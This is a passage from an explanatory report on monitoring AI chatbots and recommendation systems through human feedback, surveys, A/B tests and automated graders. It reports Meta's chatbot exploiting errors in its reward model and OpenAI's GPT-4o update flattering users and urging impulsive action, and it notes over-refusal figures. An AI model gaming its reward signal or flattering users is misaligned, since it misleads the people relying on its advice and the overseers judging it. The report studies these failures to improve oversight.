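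In a test on about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues had staff label some cases immediately and others after the conversation had ended. Label quality was nearly the same for three of the four steps. The delay lowered quality only for notes on missing information, where agreement from human and automated checkers fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. A team could therefore collect most labels later but ask staff to note missing information at once, before they forget what they had to look up.

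People preferred the updated system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the baseline's in 33%. Staff also adopted its suggestions 4.5% more often. These results support the claim that the update as a whole helped, but neither measurement compared live labels with offline ones. The helpfulness scores in the table came from automated graders, each of which agreed with experts about 80% of the time.

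A better base model could replace some of the labeling. Training on live labels raised the helpfulness score of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.373 to 0.636. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.632 without these labels and only 0.644 with them. Training a model on strong preferences between replies raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation overlap from 0.123 to 0.109. What people preferred differed slightly from what they were willing to send to a customer. Using only preferred replies that staff had also adopted raised the overlap to 0.137, with helpfulness at 0.718.

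The effect of human review is harder to judge without a comparison group. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (2025) reports on an assistant for a company conference. Internal testers asked it questions, and experts reviewed 624 interactions in two rounds a day and found 188 that needed action. The share of questions that the assistant wrongly treated as outside its scope fell from 4% to 3%. If the 624 interactions were split evenly, that would be about 12 errors before and nine after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

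### Meta's chatbots and the eighth update

Airbnb's staff could judge a reply by whether it helped solve a customer's problem. Meta had no such standard for its social chatbots, which people talk to for entertainment or company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and chose engagement as the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

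For each generation, the team sampled conversations from live traffic and removed private and unsafe material. Paid annotators picked the more engaging reply from each pair and sometimes rewrote poor ones. The team used the annotators' choices to train reward models, then trained the chatbot to produce replies that these models scored highly. Finally, the team compared the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

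The team measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of test periods in which a user engaged with the chatbots, averaged over all users, including those who never engaged. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight updates after launch raised both, though not every increase was statistically significant. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

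Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose half of a chatbot's users chat for 60 minutes a week and half for 10, so depth averages 35 minutes. If an update drives away everyone in the 10-minute group, depth rises to 60 although nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Version 12 was the update that failed. Breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, its automated scores on prompts from user traffic had looked better than ever. The reward model rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%.

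Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model. A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and it is least reliable for replies unlike those that annotators have judged. A chatbot trained hard enough against it will learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Emojis, for example, became much more common in versions 11 and 12. The team then changed the guidelines and training data, and began to treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again. The 65% threshold comes mostly from one failure, so another team would have to find its own.

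The team could partly measure how monitoring helped. One A/B test compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from older versions. The recent prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This is good evidence that up-to-date samples of live use made the chatbot more engaging, regardless of whether people or models judged the replies.

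Fresh human labels made the reward models more accurate. The November 2024 model predicted annotators' choices in the December batch of fixed conversations 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training that included December labels, accuracy on that batch was 74.2%. But no A/B test removed the annotators from the process, so their share of the gain in engagement is unknown.

Having several annotators judge the same replies was more useful for testing than for training. On test items with one randomly chosen label each, a trained reward model scored 59.0%, the same as an untrained one. On items where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. The noise in single labels had hidden the improvement. For training, single labels worked about as well as unanimous ones, so a team with little money could collect repeated labels only for the test set.

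Some of the rise in engagement had other causes. Letting users request images increased breadth by 1.7%. The next version, which also let the chatbot send images unprompted and included other improvements, added 2.1%. A different training algorithm added another 1.52% in a separate test. An A/B test of a whole update measures the combined effect of all such changes.

### Whether engagement measures benefit

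People may return to a chatbot because they enjoy its company, or because it has become a habit they would rather break. A seven-day engagement test can't distinguish between these two reasons. Nie and colleagues measured many properties of the replies, but those measurements don't show whether users felt less lonely or thought their time was well spent.

Some of the changes probably benefited users. On prompts from user traffic, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. Instruction violations, such as abandoning the personality that a character's creator specified, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an automated grader. Most of that decline came before the public launch, when the chatbot could learn only from internal use and paid annotators. On a broader set of tests, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

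Other abilities declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the baseline Llama model, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. These declines may matter little to someone chatting with an invented character, but they show that a more engaging model isn't necessarily better overall.

The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which could mean warmth or flattery. The team had reason to worry about flattery, because users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings scored such pleasantries highly. It also scored long answers above clarifying questions, because users tended to wait for the final answer before reacting. Nie and colleagues decided against rewarding the chatbot directly for predicted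 thumbs-up ratings and used the predictions only to help select training examples.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety risk because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

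OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often indicates a fault, but people can also prefer a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes to spend all their savings on a weak business idea. An honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 80%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, even though the main reward still gives the honest reply a higher score.

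The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who try out each model by talking with it, said its behavior felt slightly off. They hadn't been looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague objection against the favorable test results and released the update.

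The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. Meta's test revealed the problem with version 12 because the team wanted engagement and engagement fell. OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. Testing with more users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but would not have shown whether it gave them good advice.

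Human review had mixed results in this case. The experts noticed something that the measurements didn't show, and users' complaints after release helped reveal the fault, but users' ratings had helped cause it. One correct warning doesn't establish how reliable the experts' impressions are, because a team would also need to know how often they object to a model that turns out to be fine.

User feedback can contain information that automated graders miss, particularly when people explain what is wrong. A comment such as "you ignored the deadline" gives a developer something to check, but a thumbs-up may only mean that the user felt flattered. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that a model wrote with and without users' explanations of what was wrong. In one set of comparisons, an automated grader preferred the revision written without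 feedback 55.4% of the time and the one written with it 32.5% of the time, although the revisions without feedback fixed fewer of the problems. Relying on a grader instead of users' opinions could therefore replace one bias with another.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give experts' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. OpenAI's contract reviewers now look for flattery in real conversations, and the company replays past conversations through new models before release.

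These measures address the faults that OpenAI identified, but its account contains no figures for sycophancy before the update, while it was live or after the rollback. The company could measure progress by giving successive models the same confidently stated bad plans and false beliefs and having people count how often each model endorses them.

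## What monitoring has changed in recommendation engines

Recommendation engines get far more feedback than digital assistants, because users leave a record with every click, skip and minute of viewing. This record is better evidence of what a user will do next than of whether the user was glad to have seen an item. Meta and YouTube therefore ask some viewers directly. YouTube also uses outside evaluators, and Netflix has people check the short texts that explain its recommendations.

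### How a recommender ranks items

A service with millions of videos can't run its most accurate models on all of them for every user. On Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, a lightweight model first narrows the candidates to about 10 to 100, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. Other models then predict how the user would respond to each one, and the system ranks the videos by a score. In a simple version, the score is a weighted sum:

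score = Σ (weight of behavior k × predicted probability of behavior k)

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of finishing video A and a 2% chance of liking it. For video B, the chances are 50% and 6%. With a weight of 1 for finishing and 5 for liking, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.80, so B ranks first. If both weights are 1, A ranks first, with 0.62 to B's 0.56. Somebody has to decide what the company wants from its users' behavior, because more accurate predictions don't determine which weights are right.

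YouTube has changed how it measures what viewers want more than once. In a 2021 post, YouTube explains that clicks turned out to be misleading, because a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights may click on several videos of people merely talking about the match. In 2012 the company added viewing time to its signals, and views immediately fell by 20%. Viewing time can also mislead, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. Likes can be ambiguous too. Meta found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind.

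In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch at Google between how much of an item users finished and how they rated it. They analyzed more than two million ratings that users of a large recommendation platform gave to items they had recently consumed. Users who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but users who finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

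### Training a recommender on survey answers

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent watching videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never see or answer a survey about a given video, so a model predicts what they would have said. The company keeps some answers out of the training data to check the model, but its post doesn't include the accuracy of the predictions.

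The Google researchers give more detail about a similar method. Only about 2% of users answered their surveys, and only one in thousands of interactions came with an answer. They trained a model on these answers to estimate the chance that a user would be satisfied with any item. Then they trained a recommender to seek a reward based on both engagement and satisfaction:

reward = engagement × predicted chance of satisfaction, or 0 if that chance is below 75%

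Suppose a user would watch one video for ten minutes with a 60% chance of being satisfied, and another for six minutes with a 90% chance. Multiplying minutes by the chance of satisfaction gives 6.0 for the first video and 5.4 for the second, so the system would still recommend the less satisfying one. With the cutoff, the first video gets no reward. In live tests, multiplying without a cutoff reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

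The main A/B test ran for over a month. The control group had the same kind of recommender, trained on engagement alone. With the new reward, five-star survey answers rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11%, and dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03%, although the researchers hadn't trained the satisfaction model on any of these reactions. This is good evidence that using survey answers improved the recommendations, because little else differed between the two groups. The gains are small partly because the researchers changed only one of several programs that supply candidates for the final ranking.

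### Facebook Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey with a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Every day, the system shows it during randomly chosen viewing sessions, and viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who replied, then converts them to yes or no. It trains a small model to predict the answer from user behavior, features of the video and the main ranking model's existing predictions. The system then gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost in the ranking and demotes those with a low one.

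Meta compared this model with the rule it had previously used to guess viewers' interests:

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The three measures together imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests. Guessing "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The rule Meta used before the surveys was barely informative about viewers' interests, and Meta couldn't have learned that from clicks alone.

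In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The rise in ratings is partly to be expected, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey. The other gains are more independent evidence that the change helped. Meta used the model's predictions in several parts of the ranking process and gives no separate results for each, so it isn't clear which use helped most.

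The wording of the question also affects what a survey can improve. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a large Meta platform. They asked separate groups in 18 countries whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. Each group gave between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The researchers then used the answers, together with past behavior, to predict who would return the next day:

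| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Behavior and interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Behavior and worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Behavior and intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Meta also reports better retention for Reels, and the two results are compatible. One person's opinion of one video may predict little about whether they return the next day, but a ranking that improves the choice of many videos could still bring people back.

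Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict how users would answer the question about returning, and used it to adjust the ranking in a 14-day A/B test. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that a two-week test can't establish a longer-term benefit. As with Meta's chatbots, more visits may also reflect habit rather than benefit.

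### Objections to surveys

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a service has 1,000 frequent viewers and 1,000 occasional viewers. Of the frequent viewers, 80% are satisfied and 4% answer, which gives 40 answers, 32 of them from satisfied viewers. Of the occasional viewers, 50% are satisfied and 1% answer, which gives ten answers, five of them from satisfied viewers. The raw result is 37 out of 50, or 74%, although only 65% of all viewers are satisfied. The company can correct this by counting each frequent viewer's answer as 25 people and each occasional viewer's answer as 100.

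Bakhshi and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this weighting, based on age, region, time on the platform and past activity. This weighting corrects only for differences that the company has recorded. If satisfied people are more likely to answer than dissatisfied people of the same age, region and habits, estimated satisfaction will still be too high. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspected that users answered mainly about items they had liked, since most ratings were high. They gave negative answers three to five times as much weight in training so that they would have more influence on the model, then recalibrated its predictions. This made the model better at identifying unsatisfying items, but it couldn't recover the opinions of people who never answered.

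More surveys would provide more data but interrupt more people, so most platforms rely on predicted answers. Any errors in those predictions affect the ranking of videos that nobody has rated. *USM* (2024) uses surveys in the feed mainly to find bad experiences, which recommenders tend to neglect because negative feedback is rare. This seems a sensible use of a limited number of questions, since clicks and viewing time already provide plenty of positive signals.

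A truthful survey answer can also reward bad content. YouTube points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Asking more viewers, or asking them more carefully, wouldn't solve this problem.

### Engagement compared with stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. At the time, the ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without seeing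 which list each came from.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically vary), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the newest ones by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's engagement-based ranking, so an A/B test that measured only time spent would have favored a ranking whose political tweets people liked less.

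Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both lists. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. What people say they want may therefore be a better guide than engagement, but a platform that also wants to avoid one-sided feeds needs another rule.

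These results come from a simulated list, not from a platform that ranked by stated preferences. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and half of those came from the engagement-based ranking. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. A hostile feed also doesn't necessarily change people's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues cite Facebook and Instagram experiments of up to three months in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarization.

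A platform can use both engagement and stated opinions. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which a recommender based on users' actions produced more positive engagement than one based on their ratings, but also more negative reactions and more browsing effort. Combining the two sources kept the gain in engagement and reduced the extra browsing. Google's reward, which multiplies engagement by predicted satisfaction, is a later example of this approach.

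### YouTube's outside evaluators

YouTube uses outside evaluators for topics on which viewers' satisfaction is a poor guide, such as news and medicine. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, explains how they help limit "borderline" content, which nearly breaks the platform's rules. Each evaluated video gets up to nine opinions, and some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus and applies them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* adds that the evaluators use the same public guidelines as Google's search raters and are separate from the reviewers who remove videos for breaking the rules.

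The company announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content, and it made more than 30 changes that year. By the autumn, Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure compares January 2019 with four weeks in September and October, so it doesn't separate the evaluators' contribution from that of the other changes.

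In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the trend from outside the company. Over 15 months, they collected more than eight million recommendations that YouTube made after the latest uploads from over 1,000 news and information channels. A program estimated which of the recommended videos promoted conspiracy theories. When the researchers checked it by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

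The share of conspiratorial recommendations peaked at almost 10% around the end of 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in mid-2019. But the decline was smaller when the researchers gave more weight to recommendations that followed popular videos. By February 2020, this weighted share had risen again and was only 40% below its level when YouTube made its announcement.

The company's 70% figure could still be right, because YouTube measured viewing time and a broader category of content, several months before the outside study ended. The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't observe personalized ones. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains that outsiders must either collect recommendations this way or ask users to donate their viewing histories, which mix what the platform offered with what people chose. Both comparisons also started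 soon after an unusual peak, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

Demoting a video can affect people outside the platform too. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, found that Twitter and Reddit users shared fewer of the conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending. But Reddit users shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels as a whole. Some attention may have moved to videos that YouTube's system didn't demote because they were less obviously harmful.

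Problems remained after these changes. Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. This percentage is weak evidence on its own for Mozilla's view that the algorithm is to blame, because Faddoul and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of all viewing on YouTube comes from recommendations. If that estimate held for the volunteers, they regretted recommended videos about as often as videos they found in other ways.

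### Netflix's explanations

Netflix's reviewers check the short texts that explain its recommendations, not the choice of titles. Each text compares the recommended title with something the member has watched. One, for instance, describes a film as a "heartfelt holiday romance" much like *My Secret Santa*. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote hundreds of thousands of these texts a week, far too many for people to read.

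At Netflix, a language model writes each explanation, and automated graders check it against three essential criteria. If an explanation fails, the writing model gets the grader's reason and tries again, up to three times. More than 75% of explanations passed within this limit. Netflix dropped the rest because it would rather show no explanation than a misleading one.

Writing experts drew up the graders' criteria, and trained raters labeled about 900 explanations and gave a reason for every failure. An automated procedure then revised a grader's instructions when the grader disagreed with the human label or rejected a bad explanation for the wrong reason. The reasons matter because the writing model uses them to make its next attempt. On two of the three criteria, learning from reasons as well as labels made the graders better at catching bad explanations. On the third, the original instructions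 already worked well.

During the live experiments, people checked the graders every week:

1. Netflix drew about 300 explanations, some that had passed at once, some that had passed after revision and some that it had dropped. The sample favored newer titles, where the graders were most likely to have trouble.
2. At least three raters judged each explanation, and the majority verdict became the ground truth.
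3. The team scored the automated grader and each rater against this verdict. One score was the share of bad explanations caught, another was the share of good ones passed, and a third measured whether the grader rejected bad explanations for the right reasons.
4. The system raised an alert if any of the grader's scores fell more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. The team checked new titles separately as well.
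5. An alert would start a revision of the grader's instructions, which a person had to approve before release. Netflix kept the old instructions for a rollback.

Suppose three raters catch 95%, 92% and 89% of the bad explanations. Their average is 92% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the system raises an alert if the grader catches fewer than 86%, which is two standard deviations below the average. The limit falls when explanations are hard and the raters disagree, which avoids alerts that only reflect difficult cases. But it also falls if the raters are careless. With scores of 98%, 88% and 78%, the grader could catch as few as 68% without an alert. A team that uses this rule should also set a minimum score that doesn't depend on the raters' agreement.

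Netflix tested the explanations on its mobile app for five weeks with tens of millions of members. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them than members who didn't, and they found something to play in 0.3% more sessions. Both differences were statistically significant.

The grader stayed within its limits every week, so the system never triggered a revision. The A/B test therefore measured the value of having explanations, and the weekly review's alerts could have added little to that value. Netflix would have to compare explanations that passed the graders with unfiltered ones to measure what the graders added. Measuring the effect of weekly human review would require running the system with and without it, probably for much longer than five weeks.

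The raters still found faults that the scores didn't reveal. Some comparisons between stand-up specials were based on shared labels, despite very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every criterion and still read oddly. When such faults recur, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines, which changes the standard for both the raters and the graders. The reviewers' most useful work may therefore have been improving the criteria, but Kong and colleagues don't measure how much these revisions helped members.

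### Why ad systems need accurate click probabilities

A film recommender can work well even if all its predicted probabilities are too high, provided that it ranks the films in the right order. An ad system also uses the probabilities to set bids. If an advertiser values a click at $2 and the model predicts a 5% chance of one, showing the ad is worth an estimated 0.05 × $2, or 10 cents, and the system bids that amount. If the true chance is 3%, the ad is worth only 6 cents. In an auction where the winner pays the next-highest bid, the advertiser would beat a rival bid of 8 cents and lose 2 cents on average.

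The error makes no difference to this advertiser if the rival bids 4 cents or 12. With either estimate, the advertiser wins and pays 4 cents against the lower bid, and loses and pays nothing against the higher one. This helps explain the small effect of recalibration in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026), which replayed ad records from ten days in 2014 through a simulated auction. Recalibrating the click probabilities changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

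Recalibration often made the probabilities worse. Liu fitted corrections to the six hours before each test period, and calibration error rose in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the training run. On one day, a model's predictions were 0.3 percentage points too high on average, but in the six hours before that day they had been 0.7 points too low, so a correction based on those hours would raise predictions that were already too high. Using 12 hours of data reduced harmful corrections from 13–17 to 3–5 of 36 cases. A sparse sample from the same 12 hours, with a twentieth of the data, gave 88% of the improvement. Covering more of the day probably mattered more than having more records, although using 24 hours increased harmful corrections again.

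The closest recent production test concerns ad relevance rather than clicks. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined a model at Microsoft that estimates the chance an ad is relevant to a search. The estimates were well calibrated when they left the model, with an expected calibration error of 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points in two regions. Just before the auction, after other software had filtered the ads, the error was 7.8 and 8.1 points, although nobody had changed the model.

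An invented example shows how filtering can do this. Suppose 100 ads each have an 80% estimated chance of being relevant, and 80 of them are. A filter uses other information and keeps 50 ads, of which only 35 are relevant. The estimate for the remaining ads is still 80%, but the true share is 70%. If R is the outcome (1 for relevant, 0 for not) minus the estimate, and A is 1 for ads that the filter keeps, then among ads with the same estimate:

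average R after filtering = average R before filtering + covariance of R and A / share kept

Here the estimate was correct before filtering, so the average R was zero. The covariance is −0.05 and the filter keeps half the ads, which gives −0.05/0.5 = −0.10, so the share of relevant ads is ten percentage points lower than estimated. Recalibrating the model on all ads wouldn't help, because its estimates for them are already correct.

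Somani and colleagues instead fitted an isotonic correction to about 500,000 labeled ads that had survived the filter. They then ran a 20-day A/B test on 5% of searches in the two regions:

| Measure | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error before the auction | 7.8 → 3.1 points | 8.1 → 2.3 points |
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Quick returns from an ad | −1.2% | −2.4% |
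| Revenue measure | No significant change | No significant change |

After recalibration, the system showed fewer ads because inflated estimates had been letting irrelevant ones pass its quality threshold. People who clicked were less likely to leave the advertiser's page immediately, which suggests that the remaining ads were more useful. Some of the rise in the click rate may come from removing ads that few people would have clicked. The test gives good evidence for recalibration because the model, the filter and the auction rules stayed the same.

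A better model can also improve calibration without a separate correction. *GateSID* (2026) reports a month-long A/B test of a new recommender, with 20% of traffic in each group. The old model predicted too few clicks for both newer and older items, while the new model's average predictions were close to the observed rates. Clicks rose by 1.1% and orders by 1.6%. *GateSID* attributes the improved calibration to the new model's better representation of items, so a company that sees calibration improve after an update can't assume that recalibration caused it.

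### Calibrated recommendations

Calibration has a different meaning in "calibrated recommendations", where it refers to how closely the mix of items in a list matches the mix a person usually chooses. If 70% of what a person watches is romance and 30% is action, a ranking by predicted interest may fill all ten places in a list with romance, because each romance scores slightly higher than any action film. A calibrated list would contain about seven romances and three action films.

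*Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) illustrates how the system can find a person's mix of genres by dividing each film among its genres and weighting it by the person's rating. Suppose someone gives five stars to a film that is half romance and half comedy, and three stars to an action film. Romance and comedy each get 2.5 of the eight points, or 31%, and action gets 3, or 38%.

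Most methods follow a framework by Harald Steck, according to *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field. The system starts with an ordinary ranking and then looks for a list that balances predicted interest against the difference between the list's mix and the person's usual mix:

value of a list = (1 − λ) × predicted interest − λ × difference in mix

Suppose a list of ten romances averages 0.60 in predicted interest, and a list of seven romances and three action films averages 0.55. The all-romance list differs from the person's usual mix by 0.3, because three of its ten films would have to change to match it. With λ = 0.1, the all-romance list scores higher, 0.51 to 0.495. With λ = 0.2, the mixed list scores higher, 0.44 to 0.42.

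A list can match someone's interests perfectly even if every click probability behind it is wrong, and accurate probabilities can still produce a list with only one genre. The method also aims to match the person's past viewing, so if earlier recommendations had narrowed what the person watched, a calibrated list would preserve that narrow mix.

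## The limits, costs and legal duties of human monitoring

Netflix's live experiment couldn't show how much its weekly human checks helped, and most monitoring tools have even less evidence behind them. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources on monitoring approaches and tools. Only nine reported tests in live production, and another 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions. The other 45 gave no formal evaluation, and 42 of these came from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of companies that sell such tools. One vendor reports use by over 4,000 teams, and another has monitored more than 10 billion predictions. These numbers show that customers use the tools, but not how many faults the tools find or miss.

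Companies conducted six of the nine live evaluations and academics three. The four that the review cites as examples measured very different things:

- AlerTiger (2023) looks for unusual inputs and outputs in LinkedIn's models. Its developers report that it found several faults whose repair significantly improved business results.
- Data Sentinel (2020), also from LinkedIn, checks large datasets against rules that engineers write.
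- Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.
- A 2018 case study describes a system that warned police departments in Charlotte and Nashville about officers at high risk of a harmful incident. It deals mostly with the practical problems of running such a system.

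These results can't be combined into an average benefit, and none of the four evaluations tested what human reviewers added. Better business results after a repair don't show how many other faults the monitor missed. The review may have overlooked some live tests, because its search required a term such as "monitoring" or "drift detection" in the title or abstract. Amazon's A/B test of Alexa's rewrites, for example, used other terms.

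The available tools also match practitioners' difficulties poorly. Naveed and colleagues counted the sources that report each difficulty and those that address at least part of it:

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between goals, such as coverage and cost | 19 | 9 |
| Missing or late ground truth | 15 | 8 |
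| Privacy and control of data | 10 | 6 |
| Recognizing and measuring drift | 9 | 18 |
| Fairness and other ethical concerns | 4 | 17 |

A drift test is easy to package as software, but each organization has to decide for itself who must investigate an alarm and who may withdraw a model.

### What reviewers miss

People who oversee an AI system can overlook its errors, fail to act on them, or add errors and biases of their own, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Experiments from other fields show that some of these problems can be large.

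Rare failures are harder to notice than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among experts in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%, though they may also have tried harder because the session was obviously a test.

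A team that checks its reviewers on a balanced test set may therefore overestimate how many failures they catch in live traffic. If reviewers catch 88% of failures in the test but only 70% in live traffic, a true failure rate of 1% will appear as 0.7%.

Attention can also fall during a shift. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

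This doesn't happen in every kind of work. In English breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. A trial published in 2016 had the second radiologist read some batches in reverse order, so that the two would not be tired when reading the same cases. The order made no significant difference to cancer detection among about 1.2 million women. Radiologists detected cancer in 0.88% of women whose batches were reversed and 0.87% of the others.

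Automated advice creates a different problem. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the right category:

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
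| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Harder images could explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that even experienced readers often followed bad advice. Reviewers who see an automated grader's verdict before reading a chatbot's reply may do the same. All these experiments used images or instruments, so the effect on people reading text could be larger or smaller.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

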